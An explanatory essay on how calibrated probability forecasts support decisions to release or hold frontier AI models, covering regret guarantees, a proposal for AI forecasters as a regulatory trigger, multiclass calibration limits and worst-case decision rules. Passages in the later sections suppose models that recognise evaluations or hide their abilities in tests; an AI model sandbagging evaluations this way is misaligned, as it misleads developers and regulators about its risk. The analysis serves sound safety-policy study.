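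Foster and Hart prove that regret equals the calibration error measured by the decision's own scoring rule. They call forecasts proper-calibrated if this error goes to zero for all bounded proper scoring rules at once. Proper-calibration and no regret for every decision maker with bounded losses are therefore "one and the same". They also prove that ordinary calibration implies proper-calibration. The converse holds because the Brier score is a bounded proper scoring rule. So if forecasts stay miscalibrated in the long run, some decision maker will regret trusting them.

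The restriction to bounded losses excludes anyone who regards a catastrophe as infinitely bad. But that person's probability cutoff for acting is zero, so they would hold back every model with any chance of having the capability and wouldn't need the exact forecast.

Other papers use "no regret" in a weaker sense. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares the decision maker with someone who takes the same action every time. Calibrated forecasts pass this test for every possible set of losses, but so do some miscalibrated ones. This is a low standard for a developer. Among the 1,000 models above, the best single action is to release everything, for a total loss of 800, so a developer could incur twice the achievable loss of 400 and still have no regret in this sense.

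### AI forecasters as a regulatory trigger

The economist Jason Abaluck proposes putting the division between forecasting and deciding into law. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026), a government agency or its contractor runs several AI forecasters built on different frontier models. The forecasters can read, but not change, every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each independently forecasts the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the developer carries on as planned.

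If the probability passes an action cutoff, the developer must pause frontier development while people audit its safety. Development can resume once the forecast probability of disaster if it resumes has fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck prefers this to rules based on demonstrated capabilities because a test may measure the wrong thing, or may reveal a capability only after a dangerous change has happened.

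Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, and lists five things that it must fix.

| What the forecast must fix | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards |
| The outcome and its severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
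| The time limit | By June 1, 2029 |
| The place and population | People anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

Nobody can test calibration on disasters of this size, so Abaluck would validate the forecasters on more common events. They would have to beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They would also have to predict intermediate signs of danger, including security failures short of a disaster, how well models help with laboratory problems, and how much future models will speed up the training of other models. Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up on a small neural network, compared with about fourfold for a skilled human. The inside information should also make the forecasters more accurate than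 prediction markets and superforecasters, people with a proven record of good forecasts. Until the AI systems catch up with superforecasters, Abaluck would use both.

The forecasters would run in secure environments and send out only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. This would protect trade secrets and come close to satisfying the condition that the decision depends on the forecast alone.

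The condition about the population is harder to meet. Good calibration on release dates and benchmark scores would not show that a 0.1% forecast of a million deaths is right. The pauses would make this harder to check, because the forecasts are conditional on deployment. If regulators stop every deployment with a high forecast, nobody finds out whether the high forecasts were correct.

Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but otherwise leaves the cutoff for later analysis. The formula from the release-or-hold example suggests a much lower cutoff. If a pause cost $10 billion and prevented a disaster with a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the cutoff would be $10 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.1%.

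But a pause may not prevent the disaster. Abaluck acknowledges that the regulator needs to know how much each measure would change the risk. If the chance of a disaster is 2% with the release and still 1.5% without it, because attackers can use a rival's model, the pause removes only half a percentage point. The regulator should compare that half point, not the 2%, with the cutoff.

### Forecasters who know nothing

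One objection to trusting calibrated forecasts is that calibration is too easy to achieve. As Dawid recognized, a forecaster can be calibrated by always stating the overall average. If eight of 1,000 models are capable, that forecast would be 0.8% every time, and a developer with a 1% cutoff would release all the models and incur a loss of 800 instead of 400.

The guarantee holds despite this objection, because 800 is the lowest loss anyone can achieve with the uninformative forecasts. But it only covers how a developer uses a given forecaster, so the developer needs another way to choose one. In their earlier paper on calibeating, Foster and Hart recommend choosing by the Brier score, which is the sum of a measure of calibration and a measure of how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. They prove that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without losing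 the ability to sort cases, so nobody has to forecast the base rate every time to be calibrated.

However, the Brier score is a poor guide when dangerous cases are rare. It is 0.00794 for the forecaster who always says 0.8% and 0.00774 for the one in the table, a difference of only 2.5%, although the developer's losses differ by a factor of two. Foster and Hart give an example in which replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule reverses the ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters. A developer would do better to score forecasters by its own losses.

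Another objection is that a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the events. Dawid had doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, for example, any forecaster who follows a fixed rule will be badly miscalibrated. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can get as close to calibration as desired on every possible sequence of outcomes.

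Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature:

1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows Nature's plan, including the odds of any dice that Nature rolls. The forecaster can then work out the true probability for each day, round it to a fixed grid such as whole percentages, and have only a small calibration error.
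2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who could always do this well after learning the opponent's plan also has a randomised strategy that does equally well without learning it.
3. So there is a single randomised strategy that keeps the expected calibration error small against every plan.

Stricter tests don't solve the problem, because an ignorant forecaster can still pass if they know the test. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that shows this for any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of insight. By June 2019, the website FiveThirtyEight had given 107,962 predictions a 10% chance, and 9% of them came true. Foster and Hart think results like this shouldn't surprise anyone, because calibration on yes-or-no events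 is so easy to achieve.

The guarantee also holds for an ignorant forecaster who has achieved calibration. Acting on the forecasts is still the best way to use them, even if they are no more useful than the base rate. Some tests can detect ignorant forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart, whose work Foster and Vohra review, check whether each of several forecasters stays calibrated when the cases are sorted by what the others forecast. A forecaster who knows nothing can't reliably pass this test without knowing how the others make their forecasts. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no publicly known method does quickly on ordinary computers.

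The trick also needs many forecasts to work. Kleinberg and colleagues state the 1998 guarantee as a total calibration error that grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ forecasts, so the bound on the average error shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. Leaving constants aside, it takes about a million forecasts to bring that bound down to one percentage point, and no forecaster of frontier models will ever have that many cases.

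Even an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated, which also shows a limit of calibration in general. Foster and Vohra describe this calibration as a guarantee that the forecasts will match past outcomes when someone looks back from a distant date. A developer deciding about its next model needs a stronger guarantee, that the forecasts will match future outcomes.

Randomised forecasts have a further weakness if outcomes can react to them. A forecast may affect whether a finished model causes harm, because a developer that sees a high forecast can add safeguards, though it can't affect whether the model has the capability. Foster and Hart show that nonrandom forecasts can stay calibrated despite such reactions under a slightly weaker form of calibration, which pools nearby forecasts instead of treating 69.9% and 70% as unrelated.

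### Evidence that the forecast leaves out

The objection with the most practical weight concerns decision makers who have information that the forecast leaves out. Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, argues that the guarantee is close to a tautology, because a calibrated forecast is obviously enough for a decision maker who sees only the forecast and is judged by expected value. But organisations usually keep a human expert in the process because they think the expert may know something the forecaster doesn't. Otherwise, they could automate the decision. Hullman cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who show that forecasts calibrated on one set of information don't always let a decision maker with additional information find the best policy.

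The 1,000 models can show how much loss this might cause. Suppose evaluators notice that 40 of the 400 models with a forecast of 0.5% behaved as though they had recognised the biology tests. Suppose also that both of the capable models in the 400 are among these 40, so that 5% of the 40 are capable and none of the other 360 are. The forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, but the forecaster didn't know what the evaluators had noticed. A developer that trusts the forecast releases all 400, for a loss of 200, while one that uses the evaluators' observation holds the 40, for a loss of only 40.

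The simplest answer is to give the forecaster the evidence before the forecast, which is the purpose of Abaluck's inside access. Another is to require calibration within subgroups. If the forecasts had to be calibrated separately for models that seemed to recognise the tests, 0.5% would not have been an acceptable forecast for the 40. Foster and Hart's theorem also implies that when a decision maker can see which subgroup a model belongs to, the regret from trusting the forecast equals the calibration error within those finer groups. In the example both are 0.16 per model, the avoidable loss of 160 spread over 1,000 models. If the error is zero in every subgroup, a decision maker who knows a model's subgroup still has no reason to depart from the forecast.

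Multicalibration extends this requirement to many overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 out of concern for fairness. Multicalibration would let evaluators check the forecasts separately for, for example, models with extra training in biology and models that seem to recognise when they are being tested, even though some models belong to both groups. Hullman doubts that it is realistic in many settings where predictions are about people, and frontier models are a harder case because there are so few of them. Each extra group also leaves fewer resolved cases for finding errors.

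Subgroups help only with evidence that someone thought to record. Hullman notes that human experts also help by recognising when a forecaster's assumptions no longer hold, and an engineer who sees a model do something new has no group of past cases to put it in. A developer may also have to show afterwards that it couldn't have made a better decision about a particular model with the information it had. Even perfect calibration can't show this, because it describes groups of cases rather than single ones.

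## Why weaker forms of multiclass calibration lose the guarantee

With only two outcomes, a forecast is a single number, because the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no". Policies with several capability thresholds create more outcomes, and the guarantee then requires the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated. That can take an enormous number of cases, so forecasters usually check only parts of the list. A forecaster can pass all the usual checks and still mislead a developer so badly that the developer would have done better to ignore the forecasts.

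### How the possible forecasts multiply

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, so a model can be below High, High, or Critical in each field, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible outcomes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two fields. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same ratings, except that it is below High in self-improvement.

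The difference between High and Critical affects what a developer does. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that when the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, it paused all internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

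The levels can change. In April 2026, an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields, alongside the company's Critical Capability Levels. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

Suppose a forecaster rounds every probability to a multiple of $1/\lambda$. For $k$ outcomes, the number of possible lists that add up to 100% is

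$$\binom{\lambda+k-1}{k-1}.$$

| Outcomes | Lists in steps of 10% | Lists in steps of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 11 | 101 |
| 3 (one field) | 66 | 5,151 |
| 27 (three fields) | about 254 million | more than $10^{26}$ |

A developer with an action cutoff of 1% needs steps of 1% or smaller.

### How much data full calibration needs

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove a lower bound on the number of cases needed to check a forecaster. Let $\alpha$ be how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become fully calibrated. Consider any test that passes fully calibrated forecasters, and fails those who are at least $\alpha$ away, with a probability of two thirds or more in both cases. If the number of outcomes $k$ is large enough, the test needs at least

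$$\left(\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)^{(k-1)/2}$$

cases, where $c$ is a fixed constant. For a small $\alpha$, the number grows exponentially with $k$.

The proof uses the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. It compares two worlds where a forecaster uses the same large collection of lists, all equally common. In one world, each outcome is drawn at random with exactly the forecast probabilities, so the forecaster is fully calibrated. In the other, an outcome is drawn at random once for each list, and that outcome occurs every time the list is used. Nobody can tell the two worlds apart until a list repeats, which takes roughly as many forecasts as the square root of the number of lists. With the 254 million lists in the table, the chance of a repeat reaches 50% only after about 19,000 forecasts.

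The bound does not rule out full calibration for a single field with three levels. A weather forecaster with decades of daily records could probably check 66 lists, or even 5,151, but there are too few frontier models for someone forecasting them to do the same.

Some results from 2025 avoid the exponential growth. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, change how the errors add up. For each list and each outcome, they multiply the gap between forecast and frequency by the share of cases with that list. Adding up these weighted gaps gives the expected calibration error. They instead raise each one to a power $p$, add them up and take the $p$-th root, which makes rare lists count for less. For any $p$ above 1, they can correct an existing forecaster to within an error of $\varepsilon$, with almost no loss of accuracy, using about

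$$\left(\frac{2^{1/(p-1)}}{\varepsilon^{p/(p-1)}}\right)^2$$

cases, apart from logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 400 million cases at $p = 2$. It falls to 10,000 as $p$ becomes very large, when only the biggest weighted gap counts. But it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, the value that gives the expected calibration error.

A developer's losses add up in the same way as the expected calibration error. If the 5,151 lists were equally common, each would cover about 0.02% of the cases. Even if every list were completely wrong, the biggest weighted gap would still be well under 1%.

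Other results are about producing calibrated forecasts round by round, whatever the outcomes, as Foster and Vohra's randomising forecaster does. Older methods choose from a grid of possible lists of probabilities, and the number of rounds they need grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, $k$. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) reduced this to $k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ rounds, which is polynomial in $k$ for any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$. Its forecaster picks at random among simple sub-forecasters, each of which repeats the outcome frequencies from some recent stretch of time. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) improved the bound to $k^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ and achieved the same rate for forecasting $k$ yes-or-no events at once.

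These methods handle many outcomes much better than a grid does, but they are worse at high accuracy. As an illustration, if the hidden constants in the bounds are set to 1, a grid with 27 outcomes and an error of 10% needs $10^{27}$ rounds, while the 2026 method needs about $2 \times 10^{14}$. With three outcomes and an error of 1%, the grid needs a million rounds and the 2026 method about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Some of this growth is unavoidable. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson et al., 2025) proves that when there are enough outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of $1/\varepsilon$. A low action cutoff requires high accuracy, so these methods would need a very large number of rounds to support it.

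### Confidence, top-label and classwise calibration

In practice, forecasters use weaker forms of calibration that put many different lists into one group. Three are common.

| Form | Cases that share a group | What must happen in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | The highest probability in the list is the same, whichever outcome it belongs to | The likeliest outcome occurs that often |
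| Top-label calibration | The likeliest outcome and its probability are both the same | The likeliest outcome occurs that often |
| Classwise calibration | One particular outcome, such as Critical, has the same probability | That outcome occurs that often |

In symbols, if $f_j$ is the forecast probability of outcome $j$, $\hat y$ is the likeliest outcome according to the forecast and $Y$ is the actual outcome, the three requirements are

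$$P(Y=\hat y \mid f_{\hat y}=c)=c, \qquad P(Y=\hat y \mid f_{\hat y}=c,\ \hat y)=c, \qquad P(Y=j \mid f_j=c)=c,$$

for every probability $c$ in use and, in the classwise form, for every outcome $j$.

All three are much easier to check than full calibration. With 27 outcomes and probabilities in steps of 1%, classwise calibration has at most 27 × 101 = 2,727 groups to check, compared with more than $10^{26}$ for full calibration.

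Confidence calibration, which Guo and colleagues measured in neural networks, is weak even for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a forecaster says 70% for half of the models and 30% for the other half, while the true frequencies are 80% and 40%. The forecaster is then 70% confident in "yes" for the first half and 70% confident in "no" for the second. Those outcomes occur 80% and 60% of the time, which averages to 70%, so the forecaster is confidence-calibrated even though every forecast is ten points too low. Top-label and classwise calibration would both detect this error.

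With more than two outcomes, top-label calibration also fails to check how the remaining probability is divided among the less likely ones. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera system reports a 90% chance that nothing is in the road. It matters whether the other 10% is for a person or an animal, but the usual checks test only the 90%. Similarly, suppose a forecast gives an AI model a 90% chance of being below High, and the harm is 0 below High, 1 at High and 10 at Critical. The expected harm is 0.1 if the remaining 10% is all for High and 1.0 if it is all for Critical. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes the same point about any decision that uses the full list of probabilities when some classes are riskier than others.

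Classwise calibration checks every entry in the list, so it looks like a reasonable replacement for full calibration.

### Six forecasts that pass every check

The following example adapts one by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, who showed that forecasts can pass the usual checks without being fully calibrated. This version adds decisions based on the forecasts.

A forecaster assigns the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the outcomes none, High and Critical, using each of the six possible orderings equally often. When the forecast is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) or (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the true frequency of Critical is 0.05 lower than forecast and that of none is 0.05 higher. For the other three orderings, these differences are reversed.

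Releasing a High model causes a harm of 1, releasing a Critical model causes a harm of 10, and holding back any model causes a loss of 1.5. The expected harm from releasing a model is therefore the probability that it is High plus ten times the probability that it is Critical, and the developer releases it if this is below 1.5.

| Forecast (none, High, Critical) | True frequencies | Harm from releasing, by the forecast | True average harm | Choice based on the forecast | Better choice |
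|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.65, 0.2, 0.15) | 1.2 | 1.7 | Release | Hold |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) | 1.7 | 1.2 | Hold | Release |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 2.1 | 1.6 | Hold | Hold |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.05, 0.7, 0.25) | 2.7 | 3.2 | Hold | Hold |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.15, 0.1, 0.75) | 7.1 | 7.6 | Hold | Hold |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.15, 0.2, 0.65) | 7.2 | 6.7 | Hold | Hold |

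The forecaster passes all three checks. For example, when the forecast for Critical is 10%, the true frequency is 15% for one list and 5% for the other, which averages 10%. The errors cancel like this for every entry in the table, because any two lists that agree on one outcome differ only in swapping the other two, which makes their errors opposite. The most likely outcome always has a forecast of 70%, and it occurs 70% of the time on average, whether it is none, High or Critical.

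But the developer makes the wrong choice on the top two lists. It holds five kinds of model at a loss of 1.5 each and releases the sixth at an average harm of 1.7, so its average loss is (5 × 1.5 + 1.7)/6, or about 1.53. Holding every model would have given an average loss of 1.5. The best policy releases only the models with a forecast of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and has an average loss of 1.45. With fully calibrated forecasts, the developer could not have done worse than by holding every model.

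The guarantee fails because the errors cancel across cases that call for different actions. If the developer released the models given either of the two lists with a 10% chance of Critical, the average harm would be 1.45, as the forecasts imply, because one forecast's underestimate of harm offsets the other's overestimate. But the developer releases only the models whose harm the forecast underestimates. It holds the others and loses 1.5 on each, so it gets no benefit from their being safer than forecast.

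*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) describes many forms of partial calibration as grouping forecasts by some feature, such as the most likely outcome, and requiring the errors to average out within each group. Under full calibration, all the cases in a group have the same forecast and so lead to the same action. But a group based on the probability of Critical can contain both released and held models, so errors on the released models can be hidden by opposite errors on the held ones. Decision calibration rules out such mixed groups, while the worst-case rule accounts for the errors they can hide.

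Weaker calibration can still preserve the guarantee for particular decisions, but not for every decision at once. If High models were harmless, the developer would need only the probability of Critical, and classwise calibration would be enough. It would release every model with a 10% chance of Critical, and the average harm would be 1, as forecast. Fishelson and Mohri point out that if nothing limits how people may respond to the forecasts, only full calibration keeps the errors under control.

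Real forecasters are unlikely to make errors in such a neat pattern, but a less tidy version is plausible. A forecaster might underestimate the chance of Critical for models that hide their abilities in tests and overestimate it for models that don't. The models that hide their abilities would look safe enough to release, and a classwise check would show nothing wrong.

### Merging the outcomes into one question

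A developer choosing between release and hold could replace the three levels, or the 27 outcomes, with one yes-or-no question, such as whether the model is at least High. Ordinary calibration would then be enough, provided that the forecast for this merged question is itself calibrated and all the outcomes grouped under each answer have the same consequences.

If the original forecasts are fully calibrated, the merged ones are too, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues show. Classwise calibration doesn't always carry over. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that is calibrated for both cats and dogs, but not for "cat or dog" when someone adds the two probabilities. With three levels in one field, classwise calibration always carries over, because merging two levels leaves the third on its own, and classwise calibration covers that level. With two fields, it may not. In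 the invented example below, the four forecasts are equally common, and each outcome is calibrated separately.

| Forecast (neither, biology only, cyber only, both) | True frequencies | Biological capability, forecast | Biological capability, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.15, 0, 0.15) | 20% | 30% |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.05, 0.2, 0.25) | 40% | 30% |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.2, 0.05) | 40% | 30% |
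| (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.35, 0, 0.35) | 60% | 70% |

Adding the probabilities of "biology only" and "both" gives a forecast for the biological capability that is ten points off every time. The developer can avoid this by asking for a separate forecast of the merged question and checking it. Gopalan and colleagues also propose "projected smooth calibration", which covers every possible merged question. It guarantees that the summed probabilities are close to those of some calibrated yes-or-no forecaster. For a fixed accuracy, the number of cases needed is polynomial in the number of outcomes. However, the calibrated forecasters for different questions may be inconsistent with one another.

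The other condition fails whenever the merged outcomes differ in how much harm they do. In the six-forecast example, the forecasts for "at least High" are 30%, 80% and 90%. The average harm from releasing is above 1.5 in all three groups, so a developer who knows only these forecasts should hold everything. The average loss is then 1.5, slightly less than from acting on the full lists. But the developer can no longer see that models with a forecast of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) are worth releasing, since they are probably High but rarely Critical. If it asks "Is the model Critical?" instead, it should release both kinds of model with a forecast of 10%, which lowers the average loss to about 1.48, still above 1.45. It also has to know how many of the models that aren't Critical are High, which the merged forecast leaves out.

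Asking both questions doesn't solve the problem. The six-forecast example is calibrated for "at least High" and for "Critical", but the developer still goes wrong when it combines the answers.

A merged question can also become useless as models improve. In cybersecurity, asking whether a model was "at least High" would have given the same answer for Astra as for OpenAI's earlier models, but the company needed to know whether Astra was Critical.

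A better way to merge is by expected harm. The forecaster states one number, the average harm from releasing the model, and the developer compares it with 1.5. If models with a forecast of 1.2 cause an average harm of 1.2, and likewise for every other forecast, the developer can safely act on the forecasts, however many outcomes there are. In *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) discuss the general idea, which they credit to Noarov and Roth, of forecasting only the feature of the distribution that the decision needs. They show that one number can also guide a choice among several actions if the actions fall into a suitable order.

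The drawback is that the forecast now depends on the developer's view of the harms, so other people can't apply their own. A forecast of 1.7 could mean a 70% chance of High and a 10% chance of Critical, or a 17% chance of Critical and no chance of High. A regulator who thinks Critical models do twice as much harm as the developer assumes would put the expected harm at 2.7 in the first case and 3.4 in the second, but can't tell from the 1.7 which case it is.

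## The case for acting on the worst case the forecasts allow

Developers rarely know that a forecaster is fully calibrated. They may know only that its forecasts are right on average, either overall or within certain ranges. The worst-case rule picks the policy that does best under the least favourable truth still possible. Its supporters argue that a developer should rely on forecasts only as far as its knowledge of their calibration justifies. Kiyani and colleagues made the idea precise in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

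### Which truths a guarantee leaves open

Kiyani and colleagues describe partial calibration with test functions. A test function $h$ gives each forecast a weight, and a forecaster passes the test if its errors, multiplied by these weights, average out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\big]=0.$$

The choice of tests determines how strong the guarantee is:

- If $h$ is 1 for every forecast, passing means that the forecasts are right on average.
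- If $h$ is 1 for forecasts between 0.5% and 5% and 0 for all others, passing means that the forecasts in that bin are right on average.
- If $h(v)=v$, errors in high forecasts count for more than errors in low ones.
- A forecaster who passes every possible test is fully calibrated.

Let $q(v)$ be the true frequency of the capability among models with forecast $v$. The developer sees $v$ but not $q(v)$. If it knows that the forecaster passes all the tests in a set $\mathcal{H}$, it can rule out any truth under which the forecaster would fail one of them. The truths that remain are

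$$\mathcal{Q}=\big\{q : \mathbb{E}[h(f(X))\,(q(f(X))-f(X))]=0 \ \text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{H}\big\}.$$

This set always includes $q(v)=v$, the case where the forecasts are correct. Adding tests shrinks the set.

Write $\ell(a,p)$ for the expected loss from action $a$ when the true probability is $p$. The worst-case rule chooses the policy

$$a_{\text{robust}}=\arg\min_{a(\cdot)}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(f(X)),\,q(f(X)))\big].$$

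If the forecaster passes every test, the forecasts must be correct, so the developer acts on them as they stand. At the other extreme, the developer can't vouch that the forecaster passes any test, so the truth could be anything and the forecasts are no help. In the release-or-hold example, the developer would then hold every model, because a release could lose 100 and holding never loses more than 1.

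### When only the average is right

Suppose a forecaster gives 900 models a 0.5% chance of having the dangerous capability and 100 models a 10% chance. The developer knows only that the average forecast, 1.45%, is right. It can expect 14.5 of the 1,000 models to have the capability, but it doesn't know how many are in each group. The action cutoff is still 1%.

| True frequencies (forecast 0.5%; forecast 10%) | Loss from trusting the forecasts | Loss from holding everything | Loss from releasing everything |
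|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%; 10% (forecasts correct) | 550 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| 1.5%; 1% | 1,450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| 1.61%; 0% | 1,550 | 1,000 | 1,450 |

A developer who trusts the forecasts releases the 900 models and holds the 100. If the true frequencies are 1.5% among the 900 and 1% among the 100, it releases 13.5 capable models and loses 1,350 on them, plus 100 on the models it holds. The total, 1,450, is 450 more than it would have lost by ignoring the forecasts and holding everything. A developer following the worst-case rule holds everything, because no other policy guarantees a loss of 1,000 or less.

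The rule gives the same answer even if the developer excludes every case in which the models with the higher forecast are the safer ones. The 1.5% and 1% case is one of these, and it may seem far-fetched. Without them, the true frequency could still be 1.45% in both groups, which would mean only that the forecaster can't tell dangerous models from safe ones. Trusting the forecasts would then lose 1,405.

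However, the worst-case rule is sometimes the less cautious one. Of the 1,000 models discussed earlier, 500 have forecasts of 0.2%, 400 of 0.5% and 100 of 5%. These average 0.8%, so there are eight capable models. If only the average is known to be right, the rule releases every model, even those with a 5% forecast, which is the only warning the developer has. Releasing everything loses 800 whichever models are capable, while holding those 100 could lose 900, because all eight capable models might be among the others.

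The average may also be slightly wrong. Kiyani and colleagues extend the rule to forecasters who pass each test only to within some tolerance, and show that the guaranteed result gets worse at most in proportion to the tolerance. However, a small increase in the tolerance can still change which action the rule prescribes. If the 0.8% average could be off by 0.1 percentage points, releasing everything loses at most 900 and is still the best policy. If it could be off by 0.3 points, releasing everything could lose 1,100, and the developer should hold all 1,000 models.

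### How to find the worst case

Searching through every policy and every possible truth would be hopeless, but Kiyani and colleagues prove a theorem that makes it unnecessary. The proof treats the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the truth:

1. The developer chooses a policy, and the opponent then chooses the truth in $\mathcal{Q}$ that makes this policy look worst. By a minimax theorem, the resulting loss is the same if the opponent has to choose first.
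2. If the opponent chooses first, the developer can take the best action for each forecast separately. Its loss at a true probability $p$ is then $\text{best}(p)=\min_a \ell(a,p)$, which in the release-or-hold example is $100p$ or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. The opponent therefore looks for the truth in $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest average of $\text{best}(q(v))$. The tests limit this choice, since raising the true frequency for some forecasts means lowering it for others.
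4. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$ puts a price on each test $h_i$. At the right prices, the opponent can choose the worst probability for each forecast separately:

$$q^*(v)\in\arg\max_p\Big\{\text{best}(p)-p\cdot\sum_i \lambda_i h_i(v)\Big\}.$$

The developer then acts as if $q^*(v)$, rather than the forecast $v$, were the true probability. Once it has the Lagrange multipliers, it needs only two small calculations for each new forecast. When the average forecast is 1.45%, the multiplier is zero, because the opponent has more than enough capable models to bring both groups up to the 1% cutoff, and raising them further would not increase the developer's lowest achievable loss.

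*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) qualifies this last step. If two actions are equally good against the worst-case truth, picking either one is not necessarily safe. In the example, true frequencies of 1.5% and 1% are a worst case, since no policy can then lose less than 1,000. Releasing and holding have the same expected loss at exactly 1%, so holding the 900 and releasing the 100 is also a best reply to those frequencies. But if all 14.5 capable models were among the 100, this policy would lose 2,350.

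Sometimes the developer also has to choose at random. In one of Preciado's examples, a player who knows nothing about the odds bets on one of two outcomes, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Either bet is certain to lose under the worst odds for it, but a player who picks by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average whatever the odds. When only one action is best against the worst-case truth, neither problem arises and the theorem gives the right policy directly.

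Like the guarantee for full calibration, the theorem assumes that only expected loss matters to the decision maker.

### Forecasts that are right within bins

The rule is especially simple when forecasts are right on average within each bin. The developer replaces every forecast in a bin with the bin's average and acts as if that were the true probability.

The proof uses the shape of $\text{best}(p)$, which rises in a straight line up to the cutoff and is flat after it. The opponent can move capable models around within a bin but can't change their total. Because of this shape, spreading the true frequencies across both sides of the cutoff lowers the developer's average loss. The opponent therefore does best by making every frequency in the bin equal to the bin's average.

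In another invented example, the forecasts are right on average below 0.5%, and right on average between 0.5% and 5%.

| Forecast | Models | Average in the bin | Trusting the forecasts | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 0.2% | Release | Release |
| 0.8% | 250 | 1.4% | Release | Hold |
| 2% | 250 | 1.4% | Hold | Hold |

The two policies differ only on the 250 models with a forecast of 0.8%. If the forecasts are correct, trusting them loses 550 and the worst-case rule loses 600. But if all seven capable models in the upper bin are among those 250, trusting the forecasts loses 1,050, while the worst-case rule still loses 600. Using the worst-case rule means accepting an extra loss of 50 if the forecasts are correct to guard against this larger loss. That 50 is much smaller than the extra 450 lost through caution in the example with only one average.

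This kind of calibration is easy to get by correcting an existing forecaster on resolved cases, so Kiyani and colleagues see it as a practical starting point. Narrower bins bring the rule closer to simply trusting the forecasts. The two differ only when a bin contains forecasts on both sides of the cutoff. Kiyani and colleagues also prove, more generally, that trusting the forecasts is itself a worst-case policy if they are decision-calibrated.

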